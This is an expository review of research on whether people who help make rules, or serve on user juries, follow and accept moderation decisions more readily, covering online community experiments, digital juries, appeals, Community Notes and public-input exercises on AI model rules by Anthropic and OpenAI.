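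Involving affected people in the design could also make the public angrier. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of the research, describes a study in which participants could not agree on an algorithm because their ideas of fairness conflicted. If such a group did settle on an algorithm, some of the people it was supposed to represent would have opposed that choice. A rejected applicant who hears that affected people helped to design the system may well wonder whether those people shared the applicant's idea of fairness.

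## Do members of online communities break fewer rules when they help to make them?

The best-known studies of online rule-breaking don't show whether members break fewer rules when they help to write them, because none of the studies varied who wrote the rules. Members do follow rules more often when they can see them, and probably also when moderators explain why they removed a post.

The Germans who preferred an algorithm that stakeholders had helped develop did not have to obey it. Some online communities let members help shape the rules they have to obey, so in principle researchers can observe both participation and obedience there.

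### A claim in a handbook

Kiesler, Kraut, Resnick and Kittur claim in *Building Successful Online Communities* (2012), a handbook for people who design such sites, that "Community influence on rule making will increase compliance with the rules." The wording is from *OC Kraut Design Claims*, a list of the book's recommendations.

The list doesn't name any supporting studies. In *Evidence-based social design*, a draft introduction to the book, Resnick and Kraut explain that its advice comes from theories in economics and psychology, which generalize from observation, controlled experiments and mathematical models, and which sometimes need translating into advice. A recommendation in the handbook can therefore be a sensible inference from offline research even if nobody has tried it on a website. If this one rests on cases like the farmers who wrote their own irrigation rules, those groups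 could have followed their rules because they were unusually cooperative, not because they had written them.

One offline experiment suggests that helping to make rules increases compliance only under certain conditions. In *Compliance with rules*, 96 students played a simulated business game in which a rule-maker set rules for them. When the rule-maker's interests matched the players' own, students who had taken more part in making the rules followed them more closely. When the interests clashed, the trend reversed. Precise wording went with less obedience when interests matched and more when they clashed.

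The handbook's claim may well hold on a science forum, where most members and moderators want much the same thing. But people who want to advertise on the forum, or to get a chatbot to write malware, have aims that conflict with the rules. Asking them to help make the rules might only show them where the gaps are.

*Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023) later repeated the handbook's idea in a slightly different form, saying past evidence shows that rules communities create from their existing norms are among the most effective, and the easiest for new members to adopt. But such rules might work because members wrote them or because they fit what members already do. If nearly everyone on a gardening forum already names the plant in each photo, nearly everyone will follow a rule requiring it, even if the site's owner imposes it without asking anyone.

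### Who writes a forum's rules?

In practice, a few volunteers usually make an online community's rules. Kiene (2024), in *Identity, Legitimacy, and Voice*, interviewed 40 people who lead communities on Reddit, which hosts separate discussion groups (subreddits); Fandom, where fans write encyclopedias about films and games; and the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. These leaders adopt the rules, interpret them and decide when to change them. On Reddit they can also set up a program that warns and punishes users automatically.

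Ordinary members have some influence, but the amount varies a lot. When the cybersecurity subreddit introduced a zero-tolerance policy, a head moderator announced the changes, and members could ask questions and comment underneath. They were in much the same position as the students in the 1990 experiment who gave their opinions after the experimenter had set the goal. On the Marvel encyclopedia, members proposed a change to the layout of articles and discussed whether they could accept it.

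Kiene found that rule changes depended on leaders' time and energy, and on whether the site's software made it easy for members to give feedback. *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (2025), which covers the same three kinds of site, reports that relations between leaders and members also mattered. Leaders adopted some rules to show other communities that their own was legitimate, or to mark out its identity. Members may rarely break such rules because few ever wanted to.

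A subreddit can have its own rules without its members having helped to make them. Comparing subreddits with centrally run platforms therefore mostly measures the effect of having local moderators, not the effect of members' participation.

### Putting the rules where people can see them

The clearest evidence on behavior comes from r/science, a subreddit for discussing scientific papers. It had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators in 2016. Matias (2016), in *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, describes a 29-day experiment he ran there, in which software placed a message at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The experiment covered 2,190 discussions, with 18,264 comments from people commenting there for the first time.

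The message welcomed readers and warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. It also said that 1,200 moderators encouraged respectful discussion, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. Moderators changed the subreddit's code so that they couldn't see which discussions had the message. Matias counted a comment as breaking the rules if a moderator removed it, so moderators who knew where the message was might have affected the results by being stricter or more lenient there.

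A newcomer's comment had a 52.5 percent chance of following the rules without the message, and about 8 percentage points more with it. Newcomers also wrote 70 percent more comments with the message, which suggests that strict rules don't necessarily scare people away.

The message may not have reduced the moderators' work. If the average effects apply evenly across discussions, moderators would remove about 48 of every 100 newcomer comments posted without the message. With the message, newcomers would post about 170 comments in the same discussions, and moderators would remove about 66. The number of acceptable comments would rise from about 52 to 104, so the community gained a good deal, but a moderator who counted removals would have seen the problem get worse.

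The experiment did not vary whether people helped to make the rules. Every discussion had the same rules, and the newcomers had no part in writing them. The results show that people can start following rules more often without having helped to write them. This matters in any community that keeps growing, since the people who wrote its rules soon become a minority.

It is less clear why the message worked. It told newcomers the rules, but it also threatened removal and mentioned that there were many moderators. Matias also points out that he could only observe people who commented, so the message may have changed how people behaved, or it may have attracted more people who would have behaved well anyway.

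According to the handbook, displaying guidelines prominently may also backfire by suggesting that people often ignore them. That evidently wasn't the main effect on r/science, but reminders don't work everywhere. Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024), in *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, tested seven messages on 4,081 people who used an imitation social media newsfeed. Some messages described what other people do or approve of, and others encouraged empathy or reflection. None significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content.

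The difference has several possible explanations. The r/science message named specific offenses, appeared in the discussion itself and came from people who could delete a comment. The newsfeed messages appeared once, as people entered the site, and the researchers measured engagement with harmful posts rather than whether people broke a community's rules. The r/science result is not evidence that any polite reminder works.

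### Explaining why a post disappeared

People see rules posted at the top of a page before they write, but they get an explanation after a moderator has removed something they wrote, when they are likely to be annoyed.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) studied these explanations in a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. According to their abstract, reproduced in a forum thread called *Transparency in moderation really matters*, they sorted the explanations by topic and linked them to users' later behavior, including how often users posted and how often moderators removed those posts. Many explanations taught users about the community's norms. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) reports their main finding that users who received explanations in a community tended to post more acceptably there afterwards.

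However, moderators chose who got an explanation. They may be more likely to give one to a newcomer who seems to have made an honest mistake than to someone who has just insulted other members, and the newcomer would probably have behaved better afterwards even without it. The study therefore shows that explanations predict fewer removals, but not that they cause them. It also did not vary whether users had a say in the rules.

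Newer data could separate some of these possibilities. *Who, Why, and How* examines 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit between 2021 and 2025, and distinguishes them by who moderated, what the user had done and how the moderator worded the message. But this study is also observational, so the moderators chose whom to address and how.

Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022), in *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, describe an experiment at Facebook that some of them had run. Users who received information about the platform's rules in the week after having a post removed were less likely to have another removed. The researchers chose at random who got the information, so the difference can't be due to moderators picking the more promising users.

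The message also emphasized that Facebook's procedures were fair, so it is hard to tell whether users behaved better because they understood the rules or because they thought more highly of the company. Facebook otherwise treated the two groups the same, and it gave neither group any influence over the rules. If the emphasis on fairness helped, a company could get some of the benefit of a fair process just by describing its process well.

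### Feeling fairly treated on Twitter

The Twitter study by Katsaros and colleagues comes closest to covering participation. The researchers surveyed users whose posts had recently broken rules on hateful conduct, abuse or self-harm. Twitter had required these users to delete the offending post before they could use the site again. The researchers compared the answers of 10,487 people with Twitter's records of who broke a rule again in the next 90 days, which 22 percent did.

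About a quarter of the offenders said that Twitter had no rules on behavior or that they weren't sure whether it did, even though Twitter had just told them about a violation. A third had thought their post was appropriate, and 18.5 percent said they were defending themselves or someone else. Only 1.6 percent admitted that they had wanted to harm someone, though people with that motive have a reason to hide it. If these answers are roughly honest, much rule-breaking has little to do with rejecting the platform's authority, and a more legitimate process could do little to prevent it.

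People who thought the process was fair were slightly less likely to break a rule again. The standardized coefficient is −0.05 in the article's text and −0.07 in its diagram. Since 22 percent of people reoffended, this means that someone one standard deviation above average in perceived fairness was about two or three percentage points less likely to reoffend than someone with an average score. Perceived fairness and earlier violations together explained only 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended.

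The survey also asked about seven aspects of the process. The table shows how strongly agreement with each statement correlated with thinking the process fair and with breaking another rule:

| Statement about Twitter | Thinking the process fair | Breaking another rule |
|---|---|---|
| It treated me with respect | 0.64 | −0.09 |
| It considers my feedback about what the rules are and how to enforce them | 0.58 | −0.08 |
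| It treats everyone the same | 0.49 | −0.07 |
| I understand why it asked me to remove the post | 0.61 | −0.06 |
| It clearly explained why it didn't allow the post | 0.52 | −0.06 |
| It considered my point of view | 0.55 | −0.04 |
| It gave me a chance to give my point of view | 0.42 | −0.03 |

People who agreed with the second statement, which is about a say in the rules, reoffended slightly less, but a correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in reoffending. The statement also measures what people believe about Twitter, not whether they ever gave it feedback. People who like Twitter would tend to agree with all seven statements, and they may also have less desire to break its rules. The last statement, which is about a say in one's own case, has the weakest relationship in both columns.

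The seven aspects together had a coefficient of 0.52 with overall fairness, and overall fairness had a coefficient of −0.05 with reoffending. Multiplying the two gives −0.026, which means someone who rated the process one standard deviation better would have a risk of reoffending about one percentage point lower. Even this estimate assumes that fairness causes people to obey, which Katsaros and colleagues acknowledge their survey can't establish.

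The researchers do argue that process matters more than outcome favorability, because the seven aspects of the process were more closely related to overall fairness than agreement with Twitter's decision was (0.52 versus 0.35). The comparison slightly favors process, because they measured it with seven questions and agreement with only one, and an average of several answers usually contains less noise. People who say they understand why Twitter wanted the post removed may also partly mean that they agree.

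The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only 5.6 percent of the users who saw the invitation started the survey, and users who had already left Twitter or been banned never saw it. The model didn't account for how much people posted afterwards, so a user who felt insulted and gave up Twitter would be recorded as breaking no more rules.

People's values predicted reoffending about as well as fairness did. Users who cared more about speaking freely were slightly more likely to break the rules again, and those who cared more about feeling safe were slightly less likely to. Katsaros and colleagues doubt that a platform can do much about this. Letting users help write the rules would at least reveal their disagreement, but those who care more about speaking freely would not necessarily obey a rule after losing the argument over it.

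### Why self-governing communities are hard to compare

Comparing communities whose members make the rules with communities where moderators decide alone would not easily show whether having a say reduces rule-breaking. On Wikipedia, for example, editors wrote most of the policies and usually try to change them by discussion and consensus. But the editors who help write policies tend to be experienced and committed, so they would probably break fewer rules than newcomers even if someone else had written every policy. *Norms, Minorities, and Collective Choice Online* uses Wikipedia and the political blog Daily Kos to examine how the rules for making decisions affect what a community chooses, which is a separate question from whether people then obey.

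People also choose which communities to join and when to leave. A forum with 1,000 members might have 900 who break a total of 90 rules a month and 100 troublemakers who break five each. That makes 590 violations, or 0.59 per member. If the forum starts holding votes on its rules, and half of the troublemakers find this tedious and move to another forum, the remaining 950 members break 340 rules a month, or 0.36 each. The rate has fallen by 39 percent, although nobody who stayed has changed their behavior.

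The rules may change as well. If members vote to allow memes, moderators stop removing them, and the number of violations falls even though people post the same things as before. Good behavior can also lead to voting, because moderators of a calm community have less to fear from giving members power than moderators who regularly delete abuse.

*Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), which relates rules to members' views of governance across thousands of subreddits, gives the large number of such confounding factors as one reason moderators can't easily know which rules would work best for them. Studying more communities doesn't remove the problem, because people would still have chosen which ones to join.

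Random assignment would remove it, and researchers have done this with whole communities. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* recruited people through advertisements on Reddit and randomly assigned each of them to one of six new subreddits for four weeks of political discussion. Two of the communities had moderation that emphasized civility, two paid people to take part and two had neither. The experiment didn't test the effect of letting members choose the rules, but the same design could.

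For instance, researchers could randomly assign people to communities, let some communities write their own rules, and impose each set of rules on another community that had no say in it. PolicyKit, a tool for governing online groups, would make this easier. It lets a community write a procedure, such as a vote or a user jury, as a short program that then carries out the decision on the group's own platform. The researchers would need many more than six communities, though. With only two in each condition, one quarrelsome member or well-liked moderator could produce the whole result.

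## Do users accept moderation decisions more when other users make them?

People who serve on a jury of users think the jury is fairer than ordinary moderation. People who only read that such a jury made a decision are less impressed. They trust experts more than juries, and whether they agree with the decision matters more to them than who made it.

On r/science, volunteer moderators judged whether each comment broke the rules. On the largest platforms, algorithms and paid contractors do most of this work. A digital jury would give some of it to ordinary users. The platform picks a few, usually at random, shows them a disputed post and lets them decide what happens to it.

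### Serving on a jury

In *Digital Juries* (Fan and Zhang, 2020), 82 people decided moderation cases in juries of about six. In one version, jurors voted once without seeing each other's votes. In the other, they discussed the case in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting. For comparison, participants also saw ordinary moderation, in which the platform announced its decision and reasons without asking for their views.

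*But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of disputes in online art communities, summarizes the result by saying that participants found the juries more procedurally just than the moderation they normally encounter. They rated juries higher on legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care for people's preferences, but not on how effectively they handled harmful posts. Fifty-five percent of participants liked ordinary moderation least of the three, compared with the third we would expect if people had no preference. Its supporters mentioned speed and the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms.

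These participants had a share of decision control over other people's posts, so the experiment shows how jurors see a jury but not how it looks to the person whose post they remove. Jurors also helped produce the verdict, so they were probably more likely to agree with it than with a decision the platform had already made. They disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should bind the platform or only advise it.

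Micek and Solovey (2024), in *Examining the Impact of Digital Jury Moderation*, repeated much of this with 31 Reddit users, 19 of them liberal and 12 conservative. Juries of two to five people with similar politics had six minutes to reach a unanimous decision on each case. Both liberal and conservative jurors thought the process was fair and were satisfied with the verdicts. Conservatives were less inclined than liberals to see the process as a legitimate use of a platform's power, but the difference could be due to chance.

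The researchers then recruited other people to read the resulting feeds for two weeks. Some read feeds moderated by the juries, and others read feeds moderated by Reddit's own moderators. Reddit's moderators had removed 76 posts from the liberal collection and 72 from the conservative one, while the juries had removed six and two. Yet readers' opinions of the content did not differ significantly. Micek and Solovey conclude that a platform can give users a role in moderation without making the experience worse for everyone else. But the readers were judging the posts rather than how they were moderated, so this doesn't show that they would accept a jury's decisions more readily.

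### Reading about a jury

*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 93 American Facebook users, recruited on Mechanical Turk, about moderation decisions they had no part in. Each participant saw four real posts that might count as hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation. The researchers told them whether Facebook had removed each post and who had supposedly decided: a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a jury of users. The researchers had actually picked both the outcome and the decision-maker at random.

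Participants then responded to five statements, including one that Facebook should keep using this process. Their answers gave a legitimacy score with a possible range of 20 points.

Expert panels scored 1.68 points higher than juries and 1.81 points higher than algorithms. The remaining differences could be due to chance, including the 0.66 points by which juries trailed contractors. (Micek and Solovey cite this study as showing that users find juries more legitimate than algorithms, but the two differed by only 0.13 points.)

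Agreement with the decision had a larger effect. Moving from the strongest disagreement to the strongest agreement raised legitimacy by about 7.4 points, more than four times the gap between experts and juries. But a single step on the five-point agreement scale raised it by 1.87 points, close to the effect of replacing a jury with experts. The researchers had also chosen posts that divided people, so agreement could make more difference than it would in a decision about spam.

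Whether people agreed with a decision mattered about equally whoever had made it, which is the key result for losers' consent. If a jury made an unwelcome decision easier to accept, disagreement should have reduced the legitimacy of juries less than that of contractors or algorithms. Pan and colleagues found no sign of this, though with 93 people they could have missed a difference of a point or two between the extremes.

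*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate* reports an experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan that also varied who moderated and whether users could contest the decision. In both countries, agreement with the outcome most consistently raised perceived legitimacy.

### Why the results differ

Pan and colleagues had expected juries to seem more legitimate than expert panels, partly because of what Fan and Zhang had found. But Fan and Zhang never offered their participants an expert panel, which some might have preferred, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Their results do conflict on whether juries seem more legitimate than the moderation that platforms already use.

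Taking part probably explains some of it, because jurors who have watched others take a case seriously know something about how a jury works. Pan and colleagues deliberately kept their descriptions short, so participants had to imagine the jurors, and many imagined bad ones. Of the 24 participants who trusted juries least, 13 said jurors would apply their own beliefs. One complained that jurors "are randomly chosen and could be just about anybody."

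Another difference is that Fan and Zhang's jurors reached their own verdicts, while Pan and colleagues assigned verdicts at random, so some of their imaginary juries made decisions that participants found absurd. Given how much agreeing with a decision mattered, this alone could explain much of the gap between the two studies' results.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having some people serve on juries, letting others watch the same deliberations and telling a third group only the verdicts. They would then compare how willingly people in each group accepted the same verdict when they disagreed with it. If the observers were as accepting as the jurors, a platform could get much of the benefit of juries by letting the public watch them.

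### A better jury

Pan and colleagues' survey described its juries only vaguely, and a more carefully designed jury might do better. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, tested this with 3,000 Americans in the summer of 2023. Each participant judged 20 hypothetical panels that could label posts "harmfully misleading." The researchers told participants to suppose they disagreed with a panel's decision, so the study directly tests whether people accept decisions that go against them, though only in imagined cases.

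The table gives average legitimacy on a scale from 1 to 7. Unless otherwise noted, panel members decide without discussion, and lay members need no qualifications.

| Who decides | Legitimacy |
|---|---|
| 30 people from a nationally representative pool, who pass a test and discuss the content | 4.21 |
| Three experts in the subject | 4.17 |
| 30 politically balanced people, who pass a test and discuss the content | 4.15 |
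| Three politically balanced people | 3.61 |
| Three people from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| The head of the company | 2.79 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |

So a good lay jury can match experts. The test covered news knowledge and reasoning. People preferred 30 jurors to three, though 3,000 were no better than 30. The comparison somewhat favors the lay juries, because every expert panel had only three members. Experts who discussed the content also scored slightly higher than any panel in the table, at about 4.33. But when participants had to choose between panels, the best lay juries did as well as experts who discussed the content.

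Among the small lay juries, the one made up of the platform's own users did worst. People seem to care more that a jury is balanced and competent than that its members are fellow users. This counts against the idea that users accept decisions because people like them made them. Politics also mattered, with Republicans preferring the best lay juries to the best expert panels and Democrats preferring the experts.

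The head of the company did about as well as a coin flip, which suggests that a company could gain by handing contested decisions to almost any competent panel. But participants never saw a decision, and people who only imagine disagreeing with a panel may react differently when it labels their own post a lie.

Martel and colleagues call for research on whether legitimate panels also reduce repeat offenses and complaints. A little evidence on behavior comes from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform where committees of users judge offensive posts. *The Effects and Non-Effects of Social Sanctions* found that a committee's votes against a user led to a large but brief drop in that user's offensive posting. There was no such drop among women, who were judged by mostly male committees. The study compared lenient jurors with stricter ones, not juries with company moderators.

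### A chance to appeal

An appeal gives users a say without letting them decide cases. The British respondents who chose between visa and parking systems wanted an appeal, but that doesn't show that having one would make them feel better.

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment on unfavorable moderation decisions by an algorithm. The experiment compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decision and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeals improved these ratings.

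The appeals suggest a reason. People contested the decision, but they also objected to moderating content at all, to leaving it to a machine, and to the system's inconsistency. An appeal can restore a post, but it can't settle the other objections, which are about the rules and who applies them.

Experiments on courts are more encouraging. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, but that the gap shrinks if the AI judge holds a hearing and gives decisions that are easier to interpret. A hearing comes before the decision and an appeal comes after it, and this timing mattered to the students in the 1990 experiment on work goals. However, people seemed to prefer human judges because of beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness, not because of doubts about whether they could voice their opinions. A hearing may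 therefore help because it makes the judge look more careful.

### Crowd-written notes and AI moderators

The largest experiment in letting users judge posts is Community Notes, which adds context to posts rather than removing them. Twitter, now X, launched it in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Users write short notes on misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) explains that in the pilot, the notes with the most "helpful" ratings appeared under posts. The company later adopted a "bridging" algorithm, which favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

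This design resembles the politically balanced jury that Martel and colleagues' participants liked, but most of the evidence concerns whether the notes are accurate. MIT Sloan describes a study in which notes about COVID-19 vaccines agreed with expert judgment about 97.5 percent of the time. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) also examined the quality of notes, which people wrote and then revised after reading comments from an AI. Neither result shows whether people accept a correction more readily because other users wrote it. Martel and colleagues review research on warning labels that suggests they don't. Labels from fact-checkers work better than labels from ordinary people, and labels from AI work worst.

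People's opinions of AI moderators may be out of date, though. One of Pan and colleagues' participants objected that algorithms cannot follow the subtleties of human language, and 32 percent made some argument about how well algorithms perform. Language models now handle context far better. Martel and colleagues asked only about "a computer algorithm," which could mean anything from a list of banned words to a system that explains its reasoning. Half of Pan and colleagues' participants already thought the algorithm was the most impartial of the four, so they might trust a more capable one more.

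### From judging cases to making rules

All these studies are about applying rules. Pan and colleagues chose not to study how content policy is written, because single decisions are easier for participants to understand. Their results therefore can't support their recommendation that platforms have an independent expert panel draft their moderation guidelines.

People who reject user juries may still welcome user panels that set policy. The main complaint about juries was that jurors would apply their own beliefs. That is a fault in someone deciding whether a post breaks a rule, but a panel deciding what the rule should be is meant to consider people's values. A working paper from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes such panels, called "platform assemblies," which would adapt citizens' assemblies to decisions about a platform's policies.

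Jurors who judge cases can end up making the rules, especially when the existing ones are vague. Micek and Solovey told jurors to keep their personal views in mind while balancing free expression against a safe and comfortable site. The jurors removed eight posts where Reddit's moderators had removed 148, in effect adopting a much more permissive policy. Eight of the 30 who filled in the final survey said they would have liked clearer rules, so at least some of them didn't want to set the policy themselves.

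Platforms train moderation software partly on people's judgments of individual posts, as *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) points out, so a verdict on one post can affect decisions about many others. Using removal judgments from more than 16,000 people in the United States, the study shows that unrepresentative judges leave some groups less protected from posts those groups find toxic. Martel and colleagues suggest that well-designed juries could set the standard for such software and give it some of their legitimacy. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a juror who removes one insulting post may not know what general rule the software will draw from that decision.

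Verdicts also make poor rules if similar cases get different results. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* describes an experiment in which the same jurors unknowingly met again under new pseudonyms and judged similar cases. Juries were as consistent as individuals, but partly because discussion strengthened the majority's initial view. Their consistency doesn't mean that a different jury would reach the same verdict. In *Crowd-judging*, Kwan, Yang and Zhang studied user juries that settle disputes in an online marketplace, where jurors tend to favor their own group. They found that larger panels may not be an efficient remedy for this bias. Even so, Martel and colleagues' participants trusted larger juries more.

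A jury experiment would be evidence about rule-making only if the verdicts bound later cases, the jurors knew this, and the researchers questioned people whose posts came under the resulting rule. A simpler first step would be a survey in which everyone sees the same post removed under the same rule, such as a ban on unlabeled AI images. The researchers would randomly vary who had written the rule (the company, experts or a panel of users) and, separately, who had applied it (a contractor, an algorithm or a jury). If people who opposed the removal accepted it more when users had written the rule, regardless of who applied it, participation in rule-making would have its own effect. If acceptance depended only on who applied the rule, a company could not use the results on juries to justify consulting users about its rules.

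## What have public-input exercises on AI behavior shown?

Public-input exercises have shown that people with different views can agree on many rules for AI behavior, and that most participants like taking part. But none of the best-known exercises tested whether people accept a model's decisions more readily because the public helped write its rules.

In the exercises that AI companies have run or funded since 2023, people help to shape the rules. This is closer to what the claim describes than user juries, which mostly apply rules that somebody else wrote.

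### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, ran one of the best-documented exercises. Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of written principles. A language model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices become training data. Whoever writes the principles therefore influences how the trained model behaves.

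Huang and colleagues asked the public to write rules for an AI system. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on about 30 statements before adding one. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

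Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They also removed requests that this kind of training can't fulfill, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

To choose among the rest, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted the voters into two groups with similar voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These published sizes add up to more than 1,002, so they are best treated as approximate.) Each statement then got a score called group-aware consensus:

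group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the cutoff was 0.723. The table shows three imaginary statements that are about equally popular overall:

| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Becomes a rule |
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.720 | Just misses |
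| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.665 | Misses |

The method favors statements that both groups like over statements that one group loves and the other tolerates. This keeps the larger group from outvoting the smaller one.

The researchers set the cutoff by length, not by how much agreement a rule ought to have. They went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, because they thought a constitution of similar length was more likely to train properly. If Anthropic's list had been longer, the statement that scored 0.720 might have become a rule. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. A statement that 90 percent of every group supports scores 0.81 with two groups, 0.73 with three and 0.66 with four.

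Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

This procedure is good at finding common ground, but it largely avoids the problem of losers' consent, because few people lose when a rule needs broad support in both groups. People who wanted the chatbot to take a side on a divisive issue still lose, but less visibly, because their statement is left out and the constitution may not cover the issue at all. The researchers also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict. Someone who voted for kindness and someone who voted for objectivity could both see their principle adopted, but only one of them might like the model's answer to a question about a bad business plan.

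### How the public's model turned out

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behavior than prohibited bad behavior. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained why the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's declined to answer.

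The public's model showed less social bias, but the two models otherwise performed about the same. The public's model scored 72.3 percent on a broad test of knowledge and language, compared with 72.4 percent for the other model, and 85.6 percent on school mathematics, compared with 85.2 percent.

More surprisingly, a test found that the public's model matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model did, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Such refusals are consistent with the public's request for an impartial chatbot.

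In the closest thing to a user test, paid American raters talked to two models at once and picked the answer they preferred. They found the two about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the model with Anthropic's constitution scored 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. The difference was only just statistically significant.

The raters therefore showed no preference for the public's model. But they were comparing answers, not judging who should write the rules, so this result doesn't show how they would have reacted to a refusal if they had known it followed the public's rules.

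Huang and colleagues suggest that the high level of agreement makes it less likely that some groups will reject the principles. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not test it. They also had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution, and they call for more research on how users see and use such models.

Their two models would have been ideal for an acceptance test. Researchers could have randomly assigned users to each model, told half of each group who had written their model's rules, and recorded how people responded when the model refused a request. Comparing the two groups would have shown the effect of the public's rules, and comparing informed with uninformed users would have shown the effect of knowing who wrote them.

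Anthropic has since replaced its constitution with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It credits Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, counted 15 named external reviewers, including two Catholic clergymen. The credits mention no public survey or vote. The public's principles from 2023 may still have had some influence, but inviting experts to review a draft is different from having 1,002 people vote on one another's proposals. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, treats outsiders' role in shaping the document as one of the things that will determine its significance.

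### A thousand people and OpenAI's rules

An earlier post by OpenAI mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. In the exercise it published in August 2025, OpenAI asked people to judge sample answers rather than read its whole Model Spec.

About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and others lived in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Each participant saw 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their ranking.

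To find out whether the Model Spec matched participants' views, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by applying the Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure is limited evidence that participants agreed with the Spec. If it refers to pairs of answers, random guessing would produce 50 percent. OpenAI points out that the ranker was also trained on human preference data, so it may have agreed with participants partly because of that training rather than the Spec. A minority may also disagree with the Spec much more often than the average suggests.

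OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed rules in two ways. In the automated method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept the ones that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher, unlike the automated method, recognized that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

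OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others, and rejecting others on principle or because they were impractical. Proposals to change the Spec's most authoritative rules were the least likely to be adopted. Reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked to consider, such as mass political manipulation. Such risks are a good reason not to follow a survey blindly, but the review meant that participants had voice while the company kept decision control.

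OpenAI acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they wanted. For example, if a participant ranked a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory last because it was rude, a model could infer that the participant wanted chatbots to be less critical of conspiracy theories, and nobody would ask the participant whether that was right.

The company also says that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find such parts harder to interpret. If participation works by making a process seem fair, people need some idea of what the process was. People can understand a vote count, but it is much harder for them to judge whether a company treated them fairly when one model infers a rule from their rankings and another model tests it.

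### What OpenAI did in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains more responses from the same participants. Participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, for example, they wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. The researchers cleaned up about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests and also produced a short version with up to four compatible criteria per request.

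Then 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, individuals preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, on about three quarters of pairs.

Of these 982 people, 685 had taken part in the original study and 297 were new. If helping to write the criteria made people like the resulting answers more, the returning participants should have preferred the higher-scoring answers more often than the newcomers did. Both groups preferred them a little over 60 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence against an effect of having a say, because the study was designed to test whether the criteria predict preferences, the newcomers came from a wider range of countries, and the task was to rank answers, not to decide whether to accept a rule.

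The short version of the criteria mostly reflects the dominant views among participants. In one request, a parent wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The short version kept a criterion telling the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A religious parent might well object to such an answer. The study can predict which answer most people prefer, but not whether that parent would accept the majority's choice.

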